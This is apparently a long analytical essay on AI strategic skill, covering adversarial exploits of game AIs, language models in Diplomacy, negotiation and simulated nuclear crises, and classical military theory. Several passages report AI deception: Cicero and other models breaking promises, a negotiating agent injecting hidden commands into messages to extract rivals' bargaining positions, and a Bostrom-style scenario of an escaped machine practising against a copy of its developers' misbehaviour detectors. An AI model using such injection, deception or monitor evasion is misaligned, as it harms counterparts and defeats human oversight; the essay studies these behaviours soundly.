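Also in July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted even one win as a success. Shin had studied KataGo for months. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a standard sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the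 board and left KataGo less room to create complications. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

None of these accounts describes a trick like the ring, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo regularly even with the handicap. He did notice that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, whereas a human expert who has given away two stones would set traps and hope for a mistake. This makes sense if KataGo's search models the opponent as equally strong, because such an opponent would avoid the traps. The program may therefore have missed some chances by modelling Shin badly, though three games are far too few to measure how many.

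### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies without taking turns, and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, early versions of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, then won a live game against a new version. He kept raiding its base with a transport carrying a couple of units, and AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around to deal with them, so it never launched its attack.

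DeepMind designed AlphaStar's later training to expose habits like this. Oriol Vinyals and many colleagues described the method in 2019. After learning from records of human games, AlphaStar trained in a league with three kinds of player:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone, including frozen copies of past players, and practised most against those that gave them trouble.
- Main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents, and didn't have to be good against anyone else.
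- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

A main exploiter does roughly what the attacker did to KataGo, except that its victim keeps learning. DeepMind's comparisons supported practising against past players. Ordinary self-play produced a program that was almost as strong on average but did worse against some of its own earlier versions.

The final AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public ladder, with limits on how fast it could act. It reached the grandmaster league with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, but it was not superhuman, since the best professionals were still better. These results are also weak evidence about how exploitable it was, because its opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't study it or play the same version repeatedly.

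*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more informative on that point because it directly tested similar training in the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each trained program and trained a new one to beat it. Training in a league, or with a related method that keeps adding new opponents to a population, made programs somewhat harder to exploit, but new attackers still succeeded 97 percent of the time in one test of the population method and 88 percent in another. People could also beat the programs fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and landing well-timed low kicks. Street Fighter depends far more on reflexes than StarCraft does, so the numbers may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that AlphaStar's league removed its weaknesses.

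OpenAI Five had a much larger public test. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five attack each other's bases. It learned by self-play, with about a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, under rules that allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, some of which beat it more than once.

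Players credited some of these wins to avoiding the large battles that OpenAI Five was best at and attacking poorly defended buildings in several places. Those accounts are informal, and a few wins may have been luck. An earlier OpenAI program that played one against one is a clearer case. It beat top professionals in 2017, but people soon found that they could lure its computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them, which badly disrupted the program's play. They found this by trying odd things, without access to the program's network or a program trained to attack it.

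### Whether strategists in the real world would have the same problem

These results suggest that a program can be superhuman on average while relying on shallow concepts. KataGo's network never learned a general idea of when a ring of stones is in danger, even after its developers trained it on examples. Human beginners can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation. An AI strategist might have similar gaps. For example, it might handle ordinary elections brilliantly but misjudge one that the main opposition party boycotts, because such boycotts are rare in the records it learned from.

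People have blind spots too. They fall for confidence tricks, and Wu points out that some races to capture groups are difficult even for professionals after a lifetime of study. Generals with well-known weaknesses have still conquered their neighbours, so an exploitable AI could be a very dangerous strategist. The more important difference between people and these programs seems to be how quickly a weakness can be repaired. Someone who has learned how a confidence trick works has a fair chance of recognizing a variation on it, while KataGo lost to variations that look almost the same to a human player.

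The other reply is that the researchers needed a great many games against a program that never changed, and a real conflict seldom offers that. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each new trick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a serious weakness. The chance of finding one in *n* independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The chance of finding the weakness is about 1 percent in 10 attempts, 63 percent in 1,000 and 99.3 percent in 5,000. A government that fights one war in a generation will probably never find it, but an attacker in training will find it faster than the formula implies, because it can learn from tricks that nearly worked.

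OpenAI Five's losses weaken this reply a little. No single team made thousands of attempts, but players played thousands of games within days and could tell one another what worked. Once one person has found a weakness, others don't have to repeat the search. Pelrine needed the attacker's games to learn the ring method, but he didn't need its computing power. The method then worked on programs the attacker had never encountered.

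Which side is right therefore depends on the conflict. The weakness matters most if opponents can practise against a copy or near-copy of the strategist, and if the strategist doesn't learn from its defeats. Opponents must also be able to bring about the unusual situation. This is easy in Go, where each player places half the stones, but a small company can't easily cause a currency crisis to make a rival's planning software fail. Finally, the first failure must do enough damage that the strategist can't recover and adapt.

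A company that sells access to an AI negotiator unintentionally meets the first of these conditions, because any customer can rehearse against the AI thousands of times before a real negotiation. A military planning system is much better protected if its owners keep it secret and update it after every exercise.

In Bostrom's scenario, the developers have the best chance of finding the machine's weaknesses while it is still in the laboratory. They can freeze a copy and train attackers against it, and the attackers can be far less capable than the machine. Once the machine has escaped and begun changing itself, the frozen copy becomes a steadily worse guide to its weaknesses. The machine could also use the method against the developers. It can't copy the engineers who watch it, but if it obtained a copy of the software they use to detect misbehaviour, it could practise against that in private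 indefinitely.

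## Language models in negotiation, Diplomacy and crisis simulations

In Go and StarCraft, a program deals with its opponent only through moves. A strategist in politics or business also has to talk, often to people whose help it needs and who may be lying about their plans. The same is true in the board game Diplomacy, negotiations and simulated crises. A player has to forecast how the situation will develop, predict what each of the others will do, and search for a plan that some of them will join. A mistake in any of these can lose the game.

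### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds more than half of them wins. On each turn, players first talk privately in pairs and can promise one another anything, but no promise is binding. Everyone then writes orders for their units, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied territory fails unless a second unit supports it. That unit often belongs to another player, so progress depends on other players keeping their promises.

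### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. Meta couldn't rely on self-play alone, because the guarantee it offers in two-player contests such as poker doesn't hold when players can cooperate. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it didn't play the way human allies expected.

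Cicero starts by predicting everyone's moves from the board and the conversation. Its network learned from 125,261 online games to imitate human players, and about 40,000 of those games included messages. Imitation alone is unreliable because the network may link a phrase to a move by coincidence. A player who usually keeps promises may also have a particularly good reason to break one.

The planner therefore assumes that each player wants a good result but stays fairly close to normal human play. In this model, player *i* maximizes

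$$U_i(\pi) = u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here π is everyone's strategies, *u* is the player's expected result, τ is what the imitation network predicts for that player, and *D* measures how far the player's strategy departs from that prediction. The number λ sets how much a departure costs. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the probability of each action *a* is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

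where *Q* is the action's value to the player. Suppose the network gives a 10 percent chance that an ally will attack, and an attack is worth one point more to the ally than keeping its promise. With λ = 10, the predicted chance of an attack is still only 11 percent. With λ = 1 it is 23 percent, and with λ = 0.25 it is 86 percent. Cicero can therefore expect a betrayal without ever classifying a message as a lie.

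The planner repeats this calculation many times because each player's best action depends on what the others do. Cicero then chooses its own move with a much smaller λ than it uses for other players, so its moves depart from human habits more readily than the moves it predicts for them.

A fairly small language model writes the messages, but the planner determines what they are about by giving the model a pair of actions, called an intent. One is the move Cicero currently plans to make. The other is the move that would help Cicero most among those the recipient is reasonably likely to make. The planner updates both after every message. Experts who judged messages in 126 situations found that 93 percent fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 76 percent of messages from a language model that had neither an intent nor the state of the board.

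Finally, separate filters discard messages that are nonsensical, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as a warning to the player it is about to attack.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation on each turn. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points in a game, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. An equal share would be 14.3 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game and second among the 19 who had played at least five, which is strong play but not evidence of superhuman skill.

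The conditions probably helped Cicero. Nobody had told the players that a program was in their games, and with so little time, a strange message could pass for a hurried one. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that longer negotiations would be harder, and that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn. It could not plan for how the message would affect a relationship several game years later, and such planning is a large part of what diplomats do.

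### How much Cicero owed to tactics

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been as good as the people. Supply centres are better evidence of Cicero's advantage. With each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more centres than people did, by between 0.2 (Italy) and 6.9 (Austria).

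Sending messages contributed very little to Cicero's results in Diplomacy. In each of 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. Sending the most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random ones, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

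To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. An attempt succeeded if the player then made a suggested move that hadn't been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade one another, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade people. Some of this gap may reflect distrust, not weak arguments. The players knew that a program was in the game, most could identify it by the end, and they told it 273 deliberate lies, compared with 45 to one another. (They also sent it more than twice as many messages.)

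Tactics and persuasion therefore seem separable, at least in this game, although Cicero's tactics depended throughout on a model of how people play. Bostrom groups social modelling and persuasion into one superpower, but Cicero was much better at modelling people than at persuading them.

Researchers also disagree about Cicero's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest because its messages reflected the moves it planned at the time. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that have misled people, gives examples of agreements that Cicero broke and of one commitment it never planned to keep. The automatic check in the 24 later games found fewer broken commitments from Cicero than from people, but about half of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. A program that makes a new plan after every message can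 promise a move it plans to make and abandon it a minute later, which can still harm an ally who relied on the promise.

Search can also find plans that people have stopped considering. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages. It played Germany mainly as a naval power, whereas people traditionally build armies with Germany. Zijlstra copied some of its ideas and matched its results for a long time in one tournament. He still avoids its full opening because it relies entirely on one alliance, and experienced players learn not to do that.

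### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary language models with no special training for the game. Their software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score adds the years survived (25 if the model lasts to 1925) to the number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first of the twelve models with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6, and the lowest score was 29.4. The leaders' margins of error were about three points, so it is unclear which of the top few was best. No people played, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

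Poor tactics were the most obvious problem. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid, and models often left their units in place. The researchers rewrote the instructions, stressing that holding still never wins. With the new instructions and no change to the model itself, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France, up from three in ten.

Running games without messages can show how much of a result is due to tactics. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages the difference was only 0.65, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, better diplomacy made it less successful at gaining territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) goes further and starts with opponents that neither move nor talk, to check whether a model can play the game at all.

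Four models that played eight games each also broke 35 to 51 percent of their promises on average, and 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's unit. Duffy and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the models understood which promises would hurt their position if kept. But they also report that models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. Neither an ally nor the language models that judged the promises could easily tell a mistake from a betrayal.

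### A competition between negotiating agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people from more than 50 countries each write a prompt for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so only their instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with all the others, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where a better price for one side was worse for the other. The other two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so each side could give way on the issues least important to it.

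The researchers rated each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less from each deal, while dominant agents got more per deal. Which style earns more overall depends on the size of these effects. For example, an agent that reaches a deal 80 percent of the time and gets 45 points from each averages 36 points per negotiation, while one that gets 55 points but reaches a deal only 60 percent of the time averages 33. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents earned more overall.

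The prompt that scored best on the combined measures told the agent to prepare before negotiating. The agent had to set its priorities, decide when to walk away, consider what the other side wanted and compare possible approaches, all without revealing its reasoning. The agent reached agreement in 81 percent of negotiations and got more for itself than about 93 percent of the agents. The prompt explicitly called for opponent modelling and search, and its success suggests that GPT-4o mini could do some of both but didn't do enough without a reminder.

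Another agent was the best at claiming value for itself, partly by inserting commands into its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressing for terms close to their limits. The other agents rated it among the worst to deal with. A fake command, which would only have puzzled a human negotiator, also worked well in the Diplomacy experiments, where it shifted other players' allegiance more than twice as far as the most successful honest or dishonest argument.

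The competition can't show how well the agents negotiate compared with people. In a separate part, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, or about six per agent, but Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 per agent.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested opponent modelling more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced an action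 with a more violent one to represent an accident.

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, with a deadline | Average forecast error, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 |

The forecast errors are on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and regularly underestimated how far its opponents would go, but it escalated sharply and usually won when there was one. The deadline may not explain this change, because there were very few games and those with a deadline used different scenarios. With this few games, results at least this lopsided for GPT-5.2 would occur about 6 percent of the time even if deadlines made no difference.

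The models lost some games by misjudging an opponent whose behaviour had changed. Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of a 12-turn game and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still predicted restraint and lost. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in a simple repeated game, where it could predict its opponent's next move but didn't act on the prediction.

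Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but his main example is weaker than it appears. On the last turn of that game, GPT-5.2 signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose it, but an accident in the simulation then turned it into all-out war. The same thing happened in another of its six deadline wins, so luck may have contributed to both wins.

Eight of the options involved giving ground, from a minimal concession to surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. This behaviour may be sensible in a tournament that declares a winner every time. But a government that cared about its population would count many of those victories as disasters, so the results are better evidence of skill at the game than of judgement in a crisis.

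No people took part, so the tournament can't show how an experienced official would have done. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared the behaviour of models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices hardly reflected differences between opponents. The comparison didn't cover who would have won. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that Payne didn't use the companies' top models, which a defence ministry presumably would.

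### Running a business for a simulated year

A long plan can also fail because the planner loses track of what it is doing. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this by having a model try to make money from a simulated vending machine over roughly 2,000 messages, ordering stock and setting prices. Some runs went very well, but every model, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest, had others that collapsed. Typically the model misread its situation, for example by treating an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then pursued some irrelevant problem or gave up. Running out of memory was not the cause, since most failures came well after the model's memory had filled up.

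The original test involves little intelligent opposition, so it measures persistence more than strategy. Later versions add more. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the model. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a further version in which several models each run a machine and compete. Language models also play the suppliers, which makes the test more realistic, but results can differ between runs because a supplier happened to be generous.

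Final bank balances are a poor guide to what went wrong. A model may go bankrupt because it misjudged demand, paid too much for stock or failed to restock, and the final balance can be the same in each case. *AutoVend* lists newer tests that score separate parts of the business or trace gains and losses to particular actions. These are more useful for studying strategy, though most compare models only with other models.

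A model can also pursue its own plan without noticing a rival's. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by a developer who builds AI for governments, describes a game in the *Civilization* series. By the middle of the game, his AI agent was in the lead, with strong trade and alliances on every border. Meanwhile, over about a hundred turns, France was spreading its culture to every city on the map, which is another way to win. The agent noticed too late to stop this peacefully, destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons, and lost anyway. It apparently searched hard for ways to win but spent too little effort considering how another player might. This is a single game, but human strategists often make the same mistake.

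### Secret teams in Blood on the Clocktower

The most recent results are considerably better. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a small evil team hides among a larger good team. Only the evil players know who is on which team. The good players try to find and execute the evil leader, the Demon, who kills one player each night. In each of 386 games, one model controlled the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which means Astra would be expected to win about 92 percent of games between them.

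In one game, an evil player controlled by Astra suggested that the Demon publicly accuse it. The good players executed the accused player and confirmed that it had been evil, so they trusted the Demon for the rest of the game and lost. The plan required an unusual idea and an accurate prediction of how the good players would reason from the evidence. It resembles Bostrom's example of an AI that malfunctions on purpose to make engineers trust its successor, although here the rules called for deception.

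Patel chose the example because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often models do this. The players on each team were copies of one model, and copies may anticipate one another more easily than players on a mixed team would. There were also no human teams. Patel still sees limits in the models' long-range planning.

### Which part fails

The tests expose different failures partly because they ask for different things.

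| Test | Runs | Opponents | Most visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | 24 games | People and copies of Cicero | Weak persuasion |
| Duffy and colleagues | 20 games per model | Copies of one small model | Poor tactics |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | About 120,000 negotiations | Same model, other prompts | Conceding too much, or missing deals |
| Payne | 21 games | Three models | Misjudging the opponent |
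| *Vending-Bench* | Several per model | Very little opposition | Losing track of the situation |

Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. Better instructions and a list of legal moves removed many tactical errors in Diplomacy, and ordinary search software could remove more. Warmth and toughness also respond to instructions. Misjudging an opponent who has changed is harder to fix from outside, because nobody can write down in advance what the opponent will do. This agrees with the hide-and-seek experiments, in which GPT-5.4 chose well given its opponent's beliefs but was bad at inferring them.

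### Beating models and beating people

Only the Cicero games tested a language-using program against enough people to support much of a comparison with human skill. The other tests mostly rank models against one another. Astra's 430-point lead over an older model does not measure how well Astra would do against a good human team. KataGo's ratings have the same limitation.

A model may also beat other models in ways that wouldn't work on people, as the agent with the hidden commands did. People can also do things that the models in these tests couldn't, such as asking to speak to someone in person, checking a claim with a colleague or refusing to deal with a machine. In Cicero's league games, nobody identified it during play. Once players knew that a program was present, they got better at finding it as each game went on, and those who had met it before did best. Results against unsuspecting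 people may therefore overstate how well the same system would do once people knew about it.

### Prompts, scaffolding and practice

Every score here measures a model together with its prompt and its scaffolding, the software around it. In Cicero, most of the strategy came from a planner outside the language model. The Diplomacy software for general-purpose models did part of the search for them by working out the nearest enemies and the routes to them. Payne's simulation required each model to predict its opponent before acting, and a similar requirement changed how GPT-4 played some repeated games. A model might do worse in a real crisis without that requirement.

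A few paragraphs of instructions tripled Devstral-Small's wins, so a low score with plain instructions is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Testers looking for dangerous abilities have to try many prompts and tools, and a later user may still find a better combination.

Prior practice also makes it hard to tell how general a model's strategic skill is. Cicero learned from tens of thousands of conversations on the same website where it later played. General-purpose models were trained on text about Diplomacy, bargaining and the Cold War, and Gemini's explanation of its threats included the "rationality of irrationality", an idea from nuclear strategy. Developers can also train a model specifically to negotiate, as *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes, whereas most earlier work only improved the prompt or added outside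 software. Such training may produce a general skill or, as happened in hide-and-seek, one that works only against certain opponents, so tests need unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones.

Even a model that passed such a test would have shown its skill only in a scored exercise with a list of permitted actions. *TradeWar* (2026), which simulates trade negotiations between countries, comes with a warning that it is stylized and isn't meant to predict real negotiations or guide policy. A real trade minister can delay, leak the draft, bring in another country or lose an election halfway through, and a simulation that leaves these out can't test whether a model would think of them.

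## Strategic genius in military theory

Simulations leave out much of what goes wrong in a real conflict, and military theorists have long asked what enables a commander to cope with it. Some thought this ability was a rare personal gift. Others believed that officers could learn it from a book, or that a well-run staff could manage without it.

### Clausewitz on genius

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, left *On War* unfinished when he died in 1831. In it, he describes genius for war as a harmonious combination of powers of mind and temperament, "not one single quality". One power may be stronger than the others, but none may work against them.

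Clausewitz derives the qualities a commander needs from the conditions of war. Danger requires courage, and exhaustion requires strength of body and mind. Uncertainty and chance place heavier demands on the intellect. He estimates that three quarters of what a commander has to reckon with is more or less hidden, and the rest keeps changing. News arrives gradually and usually makes the commander doubt his plan without giving him a better one, so learning more can leave him less sure what to do.

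Clausewitz's commander needs *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance". The term originally referred to judging ground and timing by eye, but Clausewitz widens it to mean quickly recognizing a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study. The commander also needs resolution ("determination" in some translations), which is the courage to act on what he has recognized while he still has doubts. Presence of mind is the related ability to deal with a surprise, for which an ordinary response is enough if it is immediate.

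Resolution takes more than intelligence and courage. Clausewitz describes people who see keenly and don't fear responsibility, yet can't decide, because their courage and their insight operate separately. They lack a habit of mind in which the fear of hesitating overcomes every other fear, and he thinks this habit belongs to "a strong head rather than to a brilliant one". Officers who had it in a junior post often lose it after promotion, when they can see how serious a mistake would be. Each rank therefore needs its own kind of genius. The general at the top must also be a statesman, and Clausewitz denies the title of genius to Charles XII of Sweden, who won battles without achieving any worthwhile political end.

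On this account, strategic ability has several components but is not simply their sum. Success at one level of command is also weak evidence that someone will succeed at the next.

Clausewitz has a rule for when to revise a plan, which the three-part formula leaves out. In doubtful cases, the commander should keep to his first opinion until a clear conviction forces him to give it up. Clausewitz distinguishes this from obstinacy, which is resisting one's own better judgement because one dislikes being contradicted, but he admits that the two are often hard to tell apart.

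A later chapter of the book introduces friction, the many small troubles, such as late orders, bad roads and sick men, that together make even simple things difficult in war. A general's heaviest burden comes less from the enemy than from his own army, which he has to keep going by force of will as it tires and loses heart.

Many of these qualities compensate for human weaknesses. A program doesn't tire or lose its nerve at the sight of casualties, so it could do without some of the qualities Clausewitz admired most. It may also have a kind of *coup d'oeil*. The chess networks that play at grandmaster level without looking ahead recognize at once what other programs find by long calculation, although in chess the whole position is visible. But a machine that worked through people would still have to keep them motivated. GPT-4 could also predict its opponent's next move but then ignored the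 prediction, which is something like the fault of Clausewitz's clever officers.

### Jomini's principles and Sun Tzu's spies

Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer who served Napoleon and later the Russian tsar, thought that much more of strategy was teachable. His *Summary of the Art of War* (1838) rests on one main principle, that a commander should concentrate most of his force against a fraction of the enemy's at the decisive point. An army between two enemy forces can do this twice, beating one before the other arrives.

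A model from the First World War shows how much this can be worth. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester supposed that each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. If the two sides fight equally well, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays the same throughout the battle:

$$A_t^2 - B_t^2 = A_0^2 - B_0^2$$

An army of 60,000 loses to 80,000 men fighting together. If the 80,000 are split into two equal halves, the smaller army can beat the first half with about 45,000 men left (√(60² − 40²) ≈ 45, in thousands), then beat the second half with 20,000 left. Real armies don't fight to the last man, but fighting a divided enemy is still an advantage, and a cadet can learn the principle in an afternoon.

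The cadet still has to find out where the two halves are, how far apart they are and which point is decisive. Jomini knew that applying his principle took skill and character, but his critics object that nearly all the difficulty of command lies in applying it.

*The Art of War*, a Chinese work from more than 2,000 years ago traditionally attributed to Sun Tzu, puts knowledge of the opponent first. A commander who knows the enemy and himself is never in danger, while one who knows only himself wins about as often as he loses. It is best to win without fighting, by upsetting the enemy's plans or breaking up his alliances. Since the enemy is also trying to learn about the commander, war depends on deception, such as seeming weak when he is strong.

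Sun Tzu held that a general can't learn the enemy's situation from spirits, comparisons with past events or calculation, so he has to rely on people who know it. The last chapter of The Art of War describes five kinds of spy. Benthall made a similar point about machines when he argued that a predictor can't get better data by working on itself. By Sun Tzu's standard, a superhuman reasoner without informants would have only half of what a general needs.

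### Moltke and the general staff

Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who led the reforms that followed, reasoned that a state can't rely on having a genius in command when it needs one, but it can give every commander a group of trained officers to supply the talents he lacks.

The system was most successful under Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the general staff from 1857 to 1888. Candidates took a competitive examination for the war college, and only a few of its graduates joined the staff. They studied old campaigns, played war games on maps, and rotated between Berlin and the regiments. Each senior commander had a chief of staff with this training. When these officers were out of contact, they could often guess each other's decisions because they had learned to approach problems the same way.

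Moltke wrote that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and he called strategy "a system of expedients". He planned mobilization and railway timetables in great detail because he controlled them. For the operations that followed, he gave his subordinates general aims and let them choose the method.

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and then, with its German allies, defeated France in 1870–71. These victories are good evidence that an organization like the general staff can do much of what Clausewitz expected of a gifted individual. But an organization can also be excellent at moving armies while judging poorly which wars to start, much as Clausewitz said of Charles XII. In 1914, the staff's plan for a war on two fronts required an invasion of Belgium, which brought Britain into the war against Germany.

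### Luttwak's paradox

Other countries copied the general staff, and the advantage it gave Prussia shrank. In *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987), Edward Luttwak argues that strategy normally works this way. A good method for building a bridge stays good because the river doesn't react, but an opponent responds to a successful method in ways that make it less valuable. In his best-known example, an attacker may do better on a narrow, roundabout road than on a wide, direct one, because the defender expects an attack on the wide one.

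Suppose the attacker gains 10 points by using the wide road unopposed and 6 by using the narrow one, and nothing if the defender is waiting. In equilibrium each side randomizes so that the other gains nothing by favouring either road. The attacker takes the wide road with probability *p*, where

$$10p = 6(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 0.375. Now suppose engineers improve the wide road until it is worth 20.

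| Value of the wide road | Attacker uses it | Defender guards it | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 23.1% | 76.9% | 4.62 |

Doubling the road's value makes the attacker use it less, and nearly all of the improvement is wasted because the defender guards the road more.

A program can calculate this easily, so machines can apply Luttwak's logic as long as somebody has listed the roads. The most damaging reactions are often ones nobody listed. In the Second World War, British bombers carried a radar that warned them of fighters approaching from behind. German engineers built a receiver that homed in on its signal, so the radar helped the fighters find the bombers. A planner who had compared every way of using the radar but never thought of the receiver would have kept recommending the radar.

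### Betts on luck and skill

Strategic skill might hardly affect results if opponents react and chance interferes. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Betts answers ten arguments of this kind. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends".

One of the ten objections to strategy that Betts considers is that people can't distinguish genius from luck, because they judge strategies by results that nobody could have known beforehand. Winston Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in 1940 looks like great strategy now. But Britain had no clear way to win at the time, and if the Soviet Union and the United States had stayed out of the war, historians might have called the refusal reckless. Betts replies that a gamble can be reasonable even with poor odds if enough is at stake. By that reasoning, the decision should be judged by what Churchill could have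 known and what he would have lost by negotiating.

That standard is fair but difficult to apply, because a historian has to estimate the odds as they stood in June 1940 and will probably find it hard to set aside how the war ended.

Another argument is that events in war are too complex for results to follow from plans. Betts accepts that this is often true but denies that it always is. He also discusses leaders who misread their own motives, armies that follow their routines instead of the policy, and democracies whose compromises satisfy nobody. He concludes that the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully are weak at best, but that without a strategy nobody has grounds for believing that the killing serves a purpose. He favors simple plans with room for error and going to war less often.

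Betts doesn't ask whether a much better strategist would face the same odds. Such a strategist might gain most from knowing which plans not to attempt.

### Rating generals

There is an old story, possibly untrue, that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked an American general how many generals were great. About three in a hundred, came the answer, and a great general was one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi observed that if the sides are evenly matched, the chance of winning five in a row is

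$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

or about three in a hundred.

Luck can't explain every general's record. In 2017 the data analyst Ethan Arsht collected 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and applied a method from baseball. He estimated how likely an average general would have been to win each battle, mainly from the size of the two armies, and credited the actual general with the difference between that estimate and the result. Napoleon, who won 38 of 43 battles, had about 16.7 more victories than an average general would have had. Julius Caesar came second with about 7.4 more, while Robert E. Lee did slightly worse than average.

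If Napoleon's battles had been coin flips, he would have had about 1 chance in 8 million of winning at least 38. But he commanded one of the best armies in Europe for most of his career. If an ordinary general with that army would have won three quarters of the same battles, about one such general in 40 would have matched his record by chance. We can't tell from the win count whether Napoleon was a genius or merely very good, because that depends on how much of his success was due to his soldiers.

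Clausewitz names the commander's talent, the army's military virtue and national feeling as the chief moral powers in war, and says that nobody can tell in general which matters most.

Generals also choose many of their battles, and a good one avoids those he would lose, so he faces weaker opponents and fights fewer battles. Arsht's totals tend to be higher for generals with long careers, and a single defeat can end a career. The bigger problem is that battles are the wrong unit for measuring strategy, because a general can win most of them and still lose the war. Napoleon died in exile after winning nearly all of his battles, and George Washington secured American independence despite losing more battles than he won.

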